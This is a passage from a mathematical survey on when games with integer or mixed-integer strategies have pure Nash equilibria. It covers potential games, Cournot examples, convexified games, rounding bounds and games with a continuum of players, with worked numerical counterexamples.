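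Suppose $y$ units of a single resource cost $y^2$, and two players use 1 and 2 units. The provider's cost is 9. The first player pays $9 - 4 = 5$ and the second pays $9 - 1 = 8$, which leaves the provider a surplus of 4. If any positive use of the resource cost a flat 9, the potential would still exist. But neither player would add to the cost, so neither would pay, and the provider would lose 9.

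If each player uses at most one unit, the charge on a resource with $k$ users is $c_j(k) - c_j(k-1)$, as in a congestion game. If players use more than one unit, the price differences between successive units matter. A market usually has one price for all units, and in that case an exact potential requires a special demand curve.

### Cournot competition with a set-up cost

Suppose two firms each choose a whole-number output from 0 to 5. The price is $10 - q_1 - q_2$, so firm $i$'s profit is $q_i(10 - q_1 - q_2)$, minus a set-up cost of 9 if $q_i > 0$. If firm 2 makes 3 units, firm 1's profits from making 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units are 0, −3, 1, 3, 3 and 1. Profit falls and then rises as output increases, so payoffs are not single-peaked.

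With $m$ for the number of firms that produce, the game has the exact potential

$$P(q_1,q_2) = 10(q_1+q_2) - q_1^2 - q_2^2 - q_1q_2 - 9m.$$

The terms that involve $q_1$ are exactly firm 1's profit, and the same holds for firm 2. The values of $P$ are:

| | $q_2=0$ | $q_2=1$ | $q_2=2$ | $q_2=3$ | $q_2=4$ | $q_2=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_1=0$ | 0 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| $q_1=1$ | 0 | −1 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
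| $q_1=2$ | 7 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 13 |
| $q_1=3$ | 12 | 9 | 13 | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| $q_1=4$ | 15 | 11 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| $q_1=5$ | 16 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 7 |

A profile is an equilibrium exactly when its value is the highest in both its row and its column. The maximum of 16 occurs at $(5,0)$ and $(0,5)$, where only one firm produces. The profiles $(3,3)$, $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ are also equilibria, tied at a potential of 15. The potential differs from the firms' total profit, which is 6 at $(3,3)$.

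If the firms could make fractions of a unit, the set-up cost would make profit jump at zero output. Profit is higher at zero itself than just above it, so $P$ is upper semicontinuous and still has a maximum. The same reasoning works for any number of firms, a price of $a - bQ$ and costs $C_i(q_i)$ of any shape when outputs are bounded whole numbers. The potential is then

$$a\sum_i q_i - b\sum_i q_i^2 - b\sum_{i<j} q_iq_j - \sum_i C_i(q_i).$$

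Linear demand is essential for this. Take the four-move cycle in which two firms each add one unit and then take it away again, starting from outputs $q_1$ and $q_2$ with total $Q$. The costs cancel, and the movers' gains add up to zero only if

$$(q_1 - q_2)\,\big[p(Q+2) - 2p(Q+1) + p(Q)\big] = 0.$$

The bracket must be zero whenever the two outputs differ, so the price must fall by the same amount with each extra unit, except possibly at the ends of the range.

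With other demand curves, a pure equilibrium may not exist at all. Suppose the price is 10, 5 or 4 when total output is 1, 2 or 3. Firm 1 can make up to two units, the first at no cost and the second for 2. Firm 2 can make one unit for 4.5. Their profits are:

| | Firm 2 makes 0 | Firm 2 makes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 makes 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 5.5 |
| Firm 1 makes 1 | 10, 0 | 5, 0.5 |
| Firm 1 makes 2 | 8, 0 | 6, −0.5 |

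If firm 1 makes one unit, firm 2 enters. Firm 1 then prefers to make two units, because the price has already fallen most of the way. That drives firm 2 out, and firm 1 goes back to making one.

### Mixed variables and shared constraints

A potential function can also guarantee that an equilibrium exists when some variables are integers, others are continuous, and constraints link the players. Sagratella (2017), in *Algorithms for generalized potential games with mixed-integer variables*, studies games in which every player faces the same joint feasible set $\Omega$, made up of the points in a compact, convex region at which certain coordinates are integers. As in the potential games of Jordan and Kamgarpour, any profile that maximises a continuous potential over $\Omega$ is an equilibrium. Such a profile exists if $\Omega$ is non-empty and compact, whether or not the region is convex.

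In Sagratella's main example, firms sell goods at fixed prices and draw on shared, limited resources. Yes-or-no variables represent set-up costs, as in the lot-sizing game, and can also represent rules, such as a requirement that a firm meet at least two of three pollution standards. Each firm's profit depends only on its own decisions, so total profit is an exact potential even though the firms compete for resources. Any sum of profits with positive weights is an ordinal potential, so a regulator could use different weights to select different equilibria. Each of these equilibria is Pareto optimal, meaning that no feasible profile is better for one firm and at least as good for every other.

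For a maximum of the potential to guarantee an equilibrium, the players must face the same feasible set. In Jordan and Kamgarpour's game they do not, because each player picks a number and has a feasible choice only if the other's number is at least 1/2. Minus the sum of the numbers is an exact potential, and its maximum over the feasible profiles is at $(1/2, 1/2)$. But the game has no equilibrium, because either player can still gain by switching to 0.

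Some equilibria do not maximise the potential. In another of Sagratella's examples, player 1 chooses any number $x$ from 0 to 4 and player 2 chooses an integer $y$. Each wants their own number to be as large as possible, but $y$ must be at least $x$ and at most $x + 1/2$. At $(0,0)$ neither player can choose a larger number, because $x$ cannot exceed $y$ and the next integer is above $x + 1/2$. The profiles $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$, $(3,3)$ and $(4,4)$ are equilibria for the same reason. Only $(4,4)$ maximises the potential $x+y$, and both players prefer it to the others.

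This can happen without shared constraints, and with a strictly concave potential. Let player 1 choose any number $x$ from 0 to 9 and player 2 any integer $y$ from 0 to 9, with payoffs

$$76.5x - 8xy - 4.5x^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 76.5y - 8xy - 4.5y^2.$$

If both players could choose fractions, the only equilibrium would be $(4.5, 4.5)$. When $y$ must be an integer, there is an equilibrium for each $y$ from 3 to 6. The potential is about 344.0 when $y$ is 4 or 5, and about 342.1 when $y$ is 3 or 6. An algorithm that maximises the potential would therefore miss two of the four equilibria.

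*Branch-and-Cut for Computing Approximate Equilibria of Mixed-Integer Generalized Nash Games* notes that mixed-integer games with shared constraints often have no exact equilibrium, so the potential function matters for existence here. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems with Mixed-Integer Variables* (Harks and Schwarz, 2022) calls Sagratella's class "rather restrictive" but lists applications to automated driving, traffic control and transport.

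With continuous variables, players may keep making ever smaller improvements forever. If the potential is exact and players move only for gains above $\varepsilon$, they stop after at most $(\max P - \min P)/\varepsilon$ moves. In *Proximal-like algorithms for equilibrium seeking in mixed-integer Nash equilibrium problems*, Fabiani, Franci and colleagues develop methods that let the players in a potential game carry out the updates themselves.

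### Players who react differently to crowding

In a congestion game, all users of a resource get the same payoff from it. The game still has a potential function if players also have fixed personal preferences, such as a driver's liking for a scenic road, because these add payoff terms that depend only on the player's own strategy. If players react differently to crowding, a potential function may not exist.

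Milchtaich studies games in which each player chooses one resource from a common list, and the payoff from a resource never rises with the number of users but may differ between players. In the following example, which gives numbers to one of Milchtaich's, two players choose from three resources:

| | Resource 1 | Resource 2 | Resource 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 3 alone, 0 if shared | 2 | 1 |
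| Player 2 | 2 | 3 alone, 0 if shared | 1 |

Suppose player 1 starts at resource 3 and player 2 at resource 2, and they take turns, with player 1 moving first. Player 1 goes to resource 2, then 1, then back to 3, while player 2 goes to resource 3, then 1, then back to 2. All six moves are profitable, and the players end where they began. The game therefore has no potential of any kind, although no four-move cycle consists entirely of profitable moves. It still has two pure equilibria, in which one player takes resource 1 and the other resource 2.

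Milchtaich proves that every game of this class has a pure equilibrium. The proof adds the players one at a time. Suppose the players so far are in equilibrium, and a newcomer takes their best available resource. Only players already at that resource can now have a reason to move. If one does, that player moves to their own best resource, which may give someone there a reason to move, and so on. After each move, the mover's new resource has one more user than before the newcomer arrived, and every other resource has the same number. Later moves therefore cannot make the mover's choice worse relative to the alternatives, so each player moves at most once and the chain ends. With $n$ players, the procedure takes at most $n(n+1)/2$ steps.

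Players in the full game can also reach an equilibrium by themselves. From any starting profile, some sequence of best responses leads to an equilibrium, so players who respond in random order reach one with probability 1. Milchtaich relates this to animals that choose between feeding sites. In a 1979 experiment, Manfred Milinski supplied food at both ends of a tank holding six sticklebacks. On average, the fish divided themselves in proportion to the food supply at each end.

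Existence can fail if players also differ in how much they crowd others. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 have weights 1, 2 and 3, and payoffs depend on the total weight at a resource, including the player's own:

| | Resource A | Resource B | Resource C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 2 if the weight is at most 3, otherwise 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Player 2 | 1 | 2 if alone, otherwise 0 | −1 |
| Player 3 | 2 if the weight is at most 4, otherwise 0 | −1 | 1 |

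Player 1 can share A with player 2 but not with player 3, so player 1 chooses A exactly when player 3 does not. Player 3 can share A with player 1 but not with player 2, so player 3 chooses A exactly when player 2 does not. Player 2 prefers B unless player 1 chooses B, so player 2 chooses A exactly when player 1 does not. No profile satisfies all three conditions, so the game has no pure equilibrium. If the weights were equal, Milchtaich's theorem would guarantee one.

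### Luckraz's common conditions

Luckraz seeks conditions that cover potential games, supermodular games and unilaterally competitive games together. One proposed condition uses the sum of all the players' payoffs, $U(s) = \sum_i u_i(s)$. It requires that at each profile, the profitable switches to a best response either all raise $U$ or all lower it. Theorem 6.2 asserts that a finite game with this property has a pure equilibrium if no two profiles have the same value of $U$. The July 2026 version still states the theorem in this form, but a slightly altered Matching Pennies is a counterexample:

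| | $s_2 = 0$ | $s_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1 = 0$ | −1, 1 | 1.3, −1 |
| $s_1 = 1$ | 1.1, −1 | −0.8, 1 |

The four sums are 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, all different. At every profile exactly one player can gain by switching, so the condition on directions holds, but there is no pure equilibrium. As the players respond to each other, $U$ goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and then back to 0. The proof assumes that $U$ keeps moving in one direction along such a path, but the condition allows the direction to change from one profile to the next. The corollary that any profile with the highest or lowest $U$ is an equilibrium fails for the same reason.

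The argument can be repaired by requiring every profitable switch to a best response, from any profile, to change $U$ in the same direction. If every such switch raises $U$, a profile with the largest $U$ is an equilibrium, because a player who could gain there could also gain by switching to a best response, which would raise $U$ further. If every such switch lowers $U$, a profile with the smallest $U$ is an equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma is usually of this second kind, since a player who defects gains less than the other loses, and mutual defection has the smallest sum. The repaired theorem does not need the sums to be distinct. In effect, it uses $U$ or $-U$ as a potential for best responses.

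Luckraz's "generalized potential system" has a similar gap. It uses several functions $Q_1, \dots, Q_m$ and requires each player's profitable moves to raise a weighted sum of them, but the weights may differ between players. Every game satisfies this definition, because we can take $Q_i = u_i$ and have player $i$ put weight only on $Q_i$. The definition therefore does not guarantee that a pure equilibrium exists, contrary to the paper's claim. If all players had to use the same weights, the weighted sum would be a generalised ordinal potential.

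The paper's Cournot example uses the sum of the prices at each output level up to $Q$, minus costs, as its potential. This is correct only if successive units sell at different prices, as in the charging rule of Hemmecke and colleagues. With a price of $10 - Q$ and a unit cost of 1, this function rises by 6 when outputs change from $(1,1)$ to $(2,1)$, but firm 1's profit rises by only 5, from 7 to 12. The correct potential, from the formula for linear demand, also rises by 5, from 15 to 20.

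## Replacing integer strategy sets by their convex hulls

Potential functions and monotone best responses guarantee a pure equilibrium only in games of a particular form. Harks and Schwarz have an approach that works for any non-convex strategy sets, provided that best responses exist. They enlarge the game so that every strategy set is convex and every payoff is concave in the player's own strategy. Every pure equilibrium of the original game is also an equilibrium of the larger one.

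### The convexified game

The convexified game replaces each strategy set $S_i$ by its convex hull, and each payoff by its smallest concave majorant in the player's own strategy, which is the lowest concave function that is nowhere below the payoff. For a point $x_i$ in the hull and allowed strategies $s_{-i}$ of the rivals, the new payoff is

$$\phi_i(x_i, s_{-i}) = \sup\Big\{\sum_l \alpha_l\, u_i(s^l, s_{-i}) : s^l \in S_i,\ \sum_l \alpha_l s^l = x_i,\ \alpha_l \ge 0,\ \sum_l \alpha_l = 1\Big\}.$$

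The convexified payoff at $x_i$ is the highest expected payoff from any lottery over allowed strategies whose average is $x_i$. If strategies 0, 1 and 2 have payoffs 0, 1 and 3, the convexified payoff at 1 is 1.5, because an even lottery between 0 and 2 has average 1 and expected payoff 1.5.

Applying the original payoff formula to fractions generally gives a different game from the convexified one. In Sagratella's game with four integer equilibria, if one player chooses 5, the other's payoff peaks at about 4.11 over the real numbers. The smallest concave majorant joins the payoffs at neighbouring integers by straight lines, so it peaks at 4. All four integer equilibria are therefore equilibria of the convexified game, although none is an equilibrium when the formula applies to fractions.

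The definition determines payoffs only where the rivals choose allowed strategies, so the modeller may choose any convenient values elsewhere. In an example by Harks and Schwarz, one player's cost is $(1+x_2)^{x_1-1}$, and the rival's number $x_1$ can only be 1 or 2. The simpler function $(x_1-1)x_2+1$ gives the same costs at both values, so it can replace the original formula. With shared constraints, a player's strategy set is replaced by the convex hull of the strategies the player may use against the rivals' current choices.

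### The theorem of Harks and Schwarz

The proof uses the Nikaido–Isoda function, which adds up the players' gains from separate deviations. If player $i$ alone switches from $x_i$ to $y_i$, and we do this for each player in turn, the total is

$$\Psi(x,y) = \sum_i \big[u_i(y_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\big].$$

Let $V(x)$ be the largest value of $\Psi(x,y)$ over all permitted deviations $y$. Each term of $\Psi$ involves only one player's deviation, so $V(x)$ is the sum of the players' largest possible gains. None of these gains is negative, since a player can always keep their current strategy. A feasible profile $x$ is therefore an equilibrium exactly when $V(x) = 0$.

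> *Theorem of Harks and Schwarz.* A feasible profile of the original game is a pure equilibrium if and only if it is an equilibrium of the convexified game and $\phi_i = u_i$ at that profile for every player $i$.

1. Fix a feasible profile $x$, and let $M_i$ be player $i$'s highest payoff against $x_{-i}$ in the original game. It is also the highest payoff in the convexified game, because a lottery cannot pay more on average than its best outcome.
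2. The total gains in the two games are therefore $V(x) = \sum_i [M_i - u_i(x)]$ and $V^{c}(x) = \sum_i [M_i - \phi_i(x)]$. Subtracting gives
$$V(x) = V^{c}(x) + \sum_i \big[\phi_i(x) - u_i(x)\big].$$
3. No term on the right is negative. So $V(x)$ is zero exactly when $V^{c}(x)$ is zero and the payoffs agree.

The second condition is necessary. Suppose a single player gets 2, 0 and 2 from strategies 0, 1 and 2. The convexified payoff is 2 everywhere, so 1 is an equilibrium of the convexified game but not of the original. The original and convexified payoffs agree if the original payoff is linear in the player's own strategy. They also agree if all decisions are yes-or-no, since no list of zeros and ones is an average of other such lists.

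In a finite game without shared constraints, we can always choose the free payoffs so that the convexified game has an equilibrium. For fractional choices by the rivals, we use a weighted average of $\phi_i$ over nearby allowed profiles, with weights that vary continuously. The result is continuous and concave in the player's own strategy, so the Debreu–Glicksberg–Fan theorem applies. We still have to check whether any equilibrium lies at an allowed point where the payoffs agree. The choice of free payoffs can change the fractional equilibria, but not whether such an equilibrium exists.

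### Two small games

The payoffs in Example B, where each firm makes a yes-or-no decision, are linear in each firm's own strategy, so the same formulas apply to the convexified game on $[0,1]$. The only equilibrium of that game is $(1/2,1/2)$. If $b \ne 1/2$, firm A chooses 0 or 1, and firm B then wants to move to the other side of 1/2. If $b = 1/2$, this is a best response for firm B only if $a = 1/2$. Since the only equilibrium is fractional, the integer game has no pure equilibrium. $V$ is 9 at each of the four integer profiles and zero at $(1/2,1/2)$.

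The knapsack game in the tutorial by Carvalho and colleagues turns out differently. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ record whether player 1 takes the first and second items, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ do the same for player 2. Each player can take at most one item. The payoffs are

$$u_1 = x_1 + 2x_2 - 2x_1y_1 - 3x_2y_2, \qquad u_2 = 3y_1 + 5y_2 - 5x_1y_1 - 4x_2y_2.$$

The convex hull of each strategy set is the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The convexified game has three equilibria: the two pure equilibria of the original game and a fractional one with player 1 at $(2/9, 7/9)$ and player 2 at $(2/5, 3/5)$. Finding a fractional equilibrium therefore does not rule out a pure one.

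### Integral polytopes

An integral polytope is a bounded region with flat sides whose corners are all integer points. A linear objective always attains its maximum at a corner, so some optimal solution is an integer point even when fractions are allowed. Harks and Schwarz use integral polytopes for games in which each player sends a whole number of units through a network with integer capacities. When the rivals' flows are integers, the remaining capacities are too, so the player's feasible flows form an integral polytope once fractions are allowed. The original constraints, without the integer requirement, therefore describe the convex hull of the player's integer flows.

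This makes the convexified game easy to write down, but it does not guarantee an integer equilibrium. The interval $[0,1]$ in Example B is also an integral polytope. At $(1/2,1/2)$, firm A could move to 1 at no loss, but firm B would then want to leave 1/2. A flow game can have the same Matching Pennies incentives. Suppose two players each send one unit over either of two links, and one pays 1 if they use different links, while the other pays 1 if they use the same link.

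Integral polytopes do help with the search for an equilibrium. We can look for one by minimising $V^{c}$ over the allowed profiles and checking whether the minimum is zero, but each evaluation of $V^{c}$ requires solving every player's maximisation problem. When those problems are linear, linear-programming duality replaces each one with a minimisation that has the same optimal value, so the whole search becomes a single minimisation problem. In Harks and Schwarz's tests on flow games, a standard solver applied to this problem found integer equilibria faster on average than methods that solved the convexified game and then rounded.

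### Convexified equilibria as averages of mixed equilibria

Fractional equilibria have a direct meaning when payoffs have the form

$$u_i(x) = c_i^{\mathsf T}x_i + \sum_{j\ne i} x_j^{\mathsf T}Q_{ij}x_i.$$

These payoffs are linear in the player's own strategy and bilinear across players. Both games above have this form.

> *Averages theorem.* Suppose every strategy set is compact and every payoff has this form. Then a profile is an equilibrium of the convexified game, which uses the same payoff formulas, if and only if it is the profile of average strategies in some mixed equilibrium of the original game.

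Suppose the players mix independently with averages $\bar x_1, \dots, \bar x_n$. As with other separable payoffs, only the averages matter, so player $i$'s expected payoff is $u_i(\bar x)$. If player $i$ deviates to $t$, the expected payoff is $u_i(t, \bar x_{-i})$. This is linear in $t$, so if some point of the hull is a profitable deviation, some allowed strategy is too. The mixtures are therefore an equilibrium exactly when $\bar x$ is an equilibrium of the convexified game. Every point in the hull is the average of some finite mixture, so every equilibrium of the convexified game is the profile of averages of some mixed equilibrium.

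In the knapsack game, the coordinates of the fractional equilibrium are therefore the probabilities in the mixed equilibrium. If every player's average strategy in a mixed equilibrium is an allowed strategy, those averages form a pure equilibrium.

*The Cut-and-Play Algorithm* (2021) extends the correspondence to payoffs that multiply terms from several rivals, and uses it to compute mixed equilibria. The full hull may need an enormous number of constraints, so the algorithm builds only as much of it as necessary:

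1. Start with a larger convex set for each player, for example by dropping the integer requirements, and look for an equilibrium of the resulting game.
2. If there is one, check whether each player's strategy lies in the true hull. If every strategy does, write each as an average of allowed strategies, which gives a mixed equilibrium.
3. Otherwise, add a linear constraint that removes the offending point but nothing in the hull, and repeat.

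In the knapsack game, player 2's weight limit is $2y_1 + 5y_2 \le 5$. If we drop the integer requirements, player 2 can take all of the first item and 3/5 of the second. When player 1 takes the second item, this gives player 2 a payoff of 3.6, and the two choices form an equilibrium of the enlarged game. But player 2's best allowed strategy has a payoff of only 3, so adding the constraint $3y_1 + y_2 \le 3$ removes the fractional strategy without removing any point of the hull. Taking the first item alone is then a best response for player 2, which gives one of the pure equilibria.

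When strategy sets are unbounded, enlarging them can also destroy every equilibrium. Suppose one player chooses $x \ge 1$, the other chooses $\xi$ from $[1,2]$, and both get $-x\xi$. The equilibrium is $(1,1)$. If the enlarged set lets $\xi$ go down to $-1$, the second player chooses $-1$ and the first can always do better by increasing $x$. The algorithm therefore keeps refining the sets when it finds no equilibrium, and reports that none exists only once it has reached the true hulls.

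The paper also states its correspondence for unbounded sets, using the closure of each hull, but this claim is too broad. Suppose a firm either stays out or pays a set-up cost of 1 and makes any amount $t \ge 0$, earning $z$ per unit. A second player chooses $z$ from $[-1,1]$ and gets $z(5-t)$. The closure of the firm's hull includes making 5 units without a set-up, because the firm can average 5 units by setting up with an arbitrarily small probability and then making a huge amount. This choice and $z = 0$ form an equilibrium of the convexified game. But the original game has no mixed equilibrium. If $z$ is positive on average, the firm wants unlimited output. Otherwise the firm stays out, and the second player then wants $z = 1$. The correspondence does hold if the hulls are already closed, as they are for compact strategy sets and for sets defined by linear constraints with rational coefficients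 and some integer variables.

The replacement also depends on linear payoffs. If a player's payoff contains $-x^2$, choosing 0 or 2 with equal probability gives a lower expected payoff than choosing 1, although the average value of $x$ is 1 in both cases.

### Games with only irrational equilibria

A method that works with fractions cannot compute an equilibrium exactly if the only equilibrium is irrational. *When do Mixed-Integer Games Admit Rational Equilibria?* (Duguet, Harks and colleagues, 2026) studies pure equilibria in games with both integer and continuous variables. The constraints are linear, the payoffs are bilinear across players and at most quadratic in a player's own strategy, and all the data are rational.

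| Payoff in own strategy | No shared constraints | Shared constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | if an equilibrium exists, a rational one does | every equilibrium may be irrational |
| Quadratic | every equilibrium may be irrational | every equilibrium may be irrational |

The proof of the positive case starts from an equilibrium and fixes all the integer variables at their values there.

1. Each player's continuous variables must solve a linear programme whose coefficients depend linearly on the rivals' choices. The profiles that satisfy this condition form a finite union of polyhedra with rational data.
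2. No player may gain by changing integer variables. For any given integer values, a player's best payoff is the largest of finitely many linear functions of the rivals' continuous variables, one for each corner of the player's feasible set. Without shared constraints, the corners do not move when the rivals do. Comparing two such payoffs again gives polyhedra with rational data.
3. The equilibria with these integer values are the points that satisfy both conditions. They form a non-empty union of rational polyhedra, which must contain a rational point.

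Quadratic terms break the second step, because a tie between two integer choices can then lead to a quadratic equation. In the three-player example by Duguet and colleagues, restated as payoffs, players 1 and 2 each decide whether to enter, $z_i \in \{0,1\}$, and choose a level $y_i$ between $-5z_i$ and $5z_i$. Player 3 chooses $z_3 \in \{0,1\}$ and $y_3 \in [-5,4]$. The payoffs are

$$\begin{aligned}
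u_1 &= -y_1^2 + y_3y_1 - y_3z_1 + (8z_3-1)z_1,\\
u_2 &= -y_2^2 + y_3y_2 - y_3z_2 - (30z_3+1)z_2,\\
u_3 &= \big(\tfrac12 + z_2 - z_1\big)z_3.
\end{aligned}$$

If $z_3 = 1$, player 1 gains by entering and player 2 loses by entering. Player 3 then gets $-1/2$ and would rather choose 0. So $z_3 = 0$ in any equilibrium, and player 3 is content with that only if player 1 enters and player 2 stays out. But when $z_3 = 0$, players 1 and 2 face the same problem. An entrant's best level is $y_3/2$, which pays $y_3^2/4 - y_3 - 1$, and staying out pays 0. One of them enters and the other does not, so the two options must pay the same:

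$$\tfrac14 y_3^2 - y_3 - 1 = 0, \qquad y_3 = 2 \pm 2\sqrt2.$$

Only $2 - 2\sqrt2$, about −0.828, lies in player 3's range. Player 3's payoff does not depend on $y_3$, so this value is a best response and gives the game's only equilibrium, with $y_1 = 1 - \sqrt2$.

In 1951, Nash gave a three-player game with a unique, irrational mixed equilibrium, but the expected payoffs in that game multiply three players' probabilities. In this example, no term multiplies more than two variables. The irrational number arises because this game has both integer and continuous variables. If all variables are continuous and the payoffs are concave quadratic, a rational equilibrium exists whenever any equilibrium does.

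Shared constraints can produce a quadratic equation even if payoffs are linear in each player's own strategy. In the paper's second example, players 1 and 2 share one unit of capacity. An entrant uses whatever capacity the other leaves, and its return per unit also depends on the other's use, so its total return is quadratic in the other's use. Player 1 is willing to enter only if player 2 uses at most about 0.653, and player 2 only if player 1 uses at most about 0.347. In equilibrium both must enter and fill the capacity. The two limits add up to exactly 1, so the only equilibrium is at these limits, whose exact values involve $\sqrt{13/5}$.

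An irrational equilibrium can still have a useful rational approximation. In the three-player game, if $y_3 = -0.83$ and player 1 responds with $y_1 = -0.415$, player 2 can gain only about 0.002 by entering. Duguet and colleagues leave open how to compute points guaranteed to be close to an exact equilibrium. This is a stronger requirement than small gains from deviating, since a profile with small gains may be far from any equilibrium.

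### Rounding a continuous equilibrium

Rounding is a natural way to look for an integer equilibrium when the continuous version of the game is easy to solve. Sankaranarayanan (2024), in *Best-response Algorithms for Lattice Convex-Quadratic Simultaneous Games*, provides bounds that help to judge it. Each player chooses a vector of integers of any size (or, more generally, a point of a regular grid called a lattice). Stated as a payoff, player 1 maximises

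$$-\tfrac12 x^{\mathsf T}Q_1x - (C_1y + d_1)^{\mathsf T}x,$$

where $y$ is player 2's strategy and $Q_1$ is positive definite, so the payoff is strictly concave. Let $\lambda$ and $\mu$ be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $Q_1$, and let $n_1$ be the number of variables in $x$.

For any fixed $y$, rounding the best real response to an integer point moves each coordinate by at most 1/2, so the total distance is at most $\sqrt{n_1}/2$. Moving by $v$ from the best real response worsens the player's objective by $\tfrac12v^{\mathsf T}Q_1v$, so rounding worsens it by at most $\lambda n_1/8$. The best integer response worsens it by no more than that. Since any move $v$ worsens the objective by at least $\tfrac12\mu\|v\|^2$, the best integer response is within $\tfrac12\sqrt{n_1\lambda/\mu}$ of the best real one. Neither bound depends on $y$ or $d_1$.

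In an equilibrium both players round, so each also has to respond to the other's rounding. Player 1's best real response changes by $-Q_1^{-1}C_1f$ when player 2's strategy changes by $f$. Let $\sigma$ be the largest singular value of $Q_1^{-1}C_1$, which is the greatest factor by which this response can magnify the length of $f$. If player 2 has $n_2$ variables, then after rounding player 1 is at most $(\sqrt{n_1} + \sigma\sqrt{n_2})/2$ from the best real response. This gives the following guarantee:

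> *Rounding bound.* If both players round a continuous equilibrium to the nearest integers, player 1 can gain at most $\tfrac{\lambda}{8}\big(\sqrt{n_1} + \sigma\sqrt{n_2}\big)^2$ by deviating. The same bound holds for player 2 with the roles exchanged.

The rounded profile is thus an epsilon-equilibrium but need not be an equilibrium. Sagratella's first game, with best responses $9-y$ and $x$, has $\lambda = \sigma = 1$ for player 1, so the bound is 1/2. If $(4.5, 4.5)$ is rounded down to $(4,4)$, player 1 can gain exactly 1/2 by moving to 5.

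A pure equilibrium can fail to exist even if the players hardly affect each other. In one of Sankaranarayanan's examples, the payoffs are

$$-x^2 + 0.2xy + 0.9x \qquad \text{and} \qquad -y^2 - 0.2xy + 1.1y.$$

The continuous equilibrium is $(1/2,1/2)$, $\sigma$ is 0.1 for each player, and the bound is about 0.30. At each of the four integer profiles obtained by rounding, one player can gain 0.1 by deviating, and the best responses cycle through all four.

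The strength of the guarantee depends on the scale of the game. A possible gain of 0.3 hardly matters to a firm with a profit of thousands, but it may matter a lot for a yes-or-no decision. Constraints can also make rounding impossible. In the enlarged knapsack game, player 2's strategy $(1, 3/5)$ rounds to $(1,1)$, which exceeds the weight limit.

Sankaranarayanan lets the players repeatedly make their best integer responses instead of rounding an equilibrium. If every singular value of $Q_1^{-1}C_1$ and of player 2's corresponding matrix is below 1, this process always ends in a pure equilibrium or a cycle. If it ends in a cycle, a mixed equilibrium of the finite game on the strategies in the cycle is an approximate equilibrium of the whole game. The guaranteed bound on the error is large. It is about 5.2 in the example above, even though mixing 0 and 1 equally is an exact equilibrium there.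 In tests on 240 pricing games with two to five retailers, the method always found an equilibrium to within numerical error, and Sankaranarayanan conjectures that it always does when the singular values are below 1.

If the players affect each other more strongly, the process may never converge. With payoffs $-x^2 + 4xy$ and $-y^2 + 4xy$, players who start at $(5,5)$ move to $(10,10)$, then $(20,20)$, and so on. Yet the game has an equilibrium at $(0,0)$ and an exact potential.

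For games without an exact equilibrium, *Branch-and-Cut for Computing Approximate Equilibria of Mixed-Integer Generalized Nash Games* computes the smallest multiplicative error at which an approximate equilibrium exists. Some classes of games have enough structure that rounding can lead to an exact integer equilibrium. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (2026) studies players who divide whole-number demands among shared resources, subject to limits with a special combinatorial structure. Costs are affine and increasing, with rational coefficients that may differ between players. The paper's procedure combines rounding with successively smaller units and returns an exact equilibrium when the unit size reaches 1.

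## Games with many players

When two players round a fractional equilibrium to integers, each faces the full change in the other's strategy. In a large population, some players can round up while others round down, so the average hardly changes. If each player's payoff depends on the others' strategies only through averages, a large game has at least an approximate pure equilibrium, even though each strategy set still has gaps.

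### Conformists and contrarians

Suppose each of $n$ players chooses 0 or 1 and, apart from their own choice, cares only about the share of players who choose 1. With one player, the share can only be 0 or 1. With $n$ players, it can be $0, 1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$, so every number from 0 to 1 is within $1/(2n)$ of a possible share, which is 0.005 for 100 players.

The following game simplifies an example from *Strict pure strategy Nash equilibria in large finite-player games* (Carmona and Podczeck, 2021). Let the number of players $n$ be even and, for each player, let $e$ be the share of the other players who choose 1. Half the players are conformists, who get $e$ from choosing 1 and $1-e$ from choosing 0. The rest are contrarians, who get $1-e$ from choosing 1 and $e$ from choosing 0. With $n = 2$, this is Matching Pennies.

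The game has no pure equilibrium for any even $n$. In a pure equilibrium, a conformist who chooses 0 would need $e \le 1/2$, and one who chooses 1 would need $e \ge 1/2$. But $e$ is larger for a player who chooses 0, who sees one more 1 among the others, so all the conformists must make the same choice. Suppose they all choose 0. Each contrarian then sees fewer than half of the others choosing 1, so all the contrarians choose 1. But then each conformist sees $n/2$ of the other $n-1$ players choosing 1, which is more than half, and wants to switch. The same argument works if the conformists all choose 1.

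If exactly $n/2$ players choose 1, no matter which ones, contrarians have no reason to switch, and a conformist can gain only $1/(n-1)$ by switching. With 100 players, this profile is an epsilon-equilibrium with epsilon about 0.01.

### A continuum of players

The remaining gain disappears if the players are the points of the interval $[0,1]$. The share choosing a strategy is then the total length, or measure, of the set of players who choose it, and no single player can change that share. In the game above, any profile in which a set of measure 1/2 chooses 1 is an exact pure equilibrium.

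Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, proved a general result for such populations:

> *Schmeidler's theorem.* Let a continuum of players choose from a finite set of strategies. Suppose each player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and on the share of the population choosing each strategy, and is continuous in those shares. Suppose also that, for any shares and any two strategies, the set of players who prefer the first to the second is measurable. Then the game has a pure equilibrium.

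Equilibrium here means that every player chooses a best response, except possibly a set of players with measure zero.

The first step is to find a mixed equilibrium by a fixed-point argument much like Glicksberg's. It works even if payoffs depend on more than the shares, as long as they are continuous in the whole profile.

The second step replaces the mixtures by pure strategies without changing the shares. It uses a theorem about measures without atoms, meaning that any set of positive measure splits into two smaller sets of positive measure:

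> *Lyapunov's theorem.* Let $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_d$ be finite measures without atoms on the same set. As $A$ ranges over the measurable subsets, the vectors $(\mu_1(A), \dots, \mu_d(A))$ form a compact, convex set.

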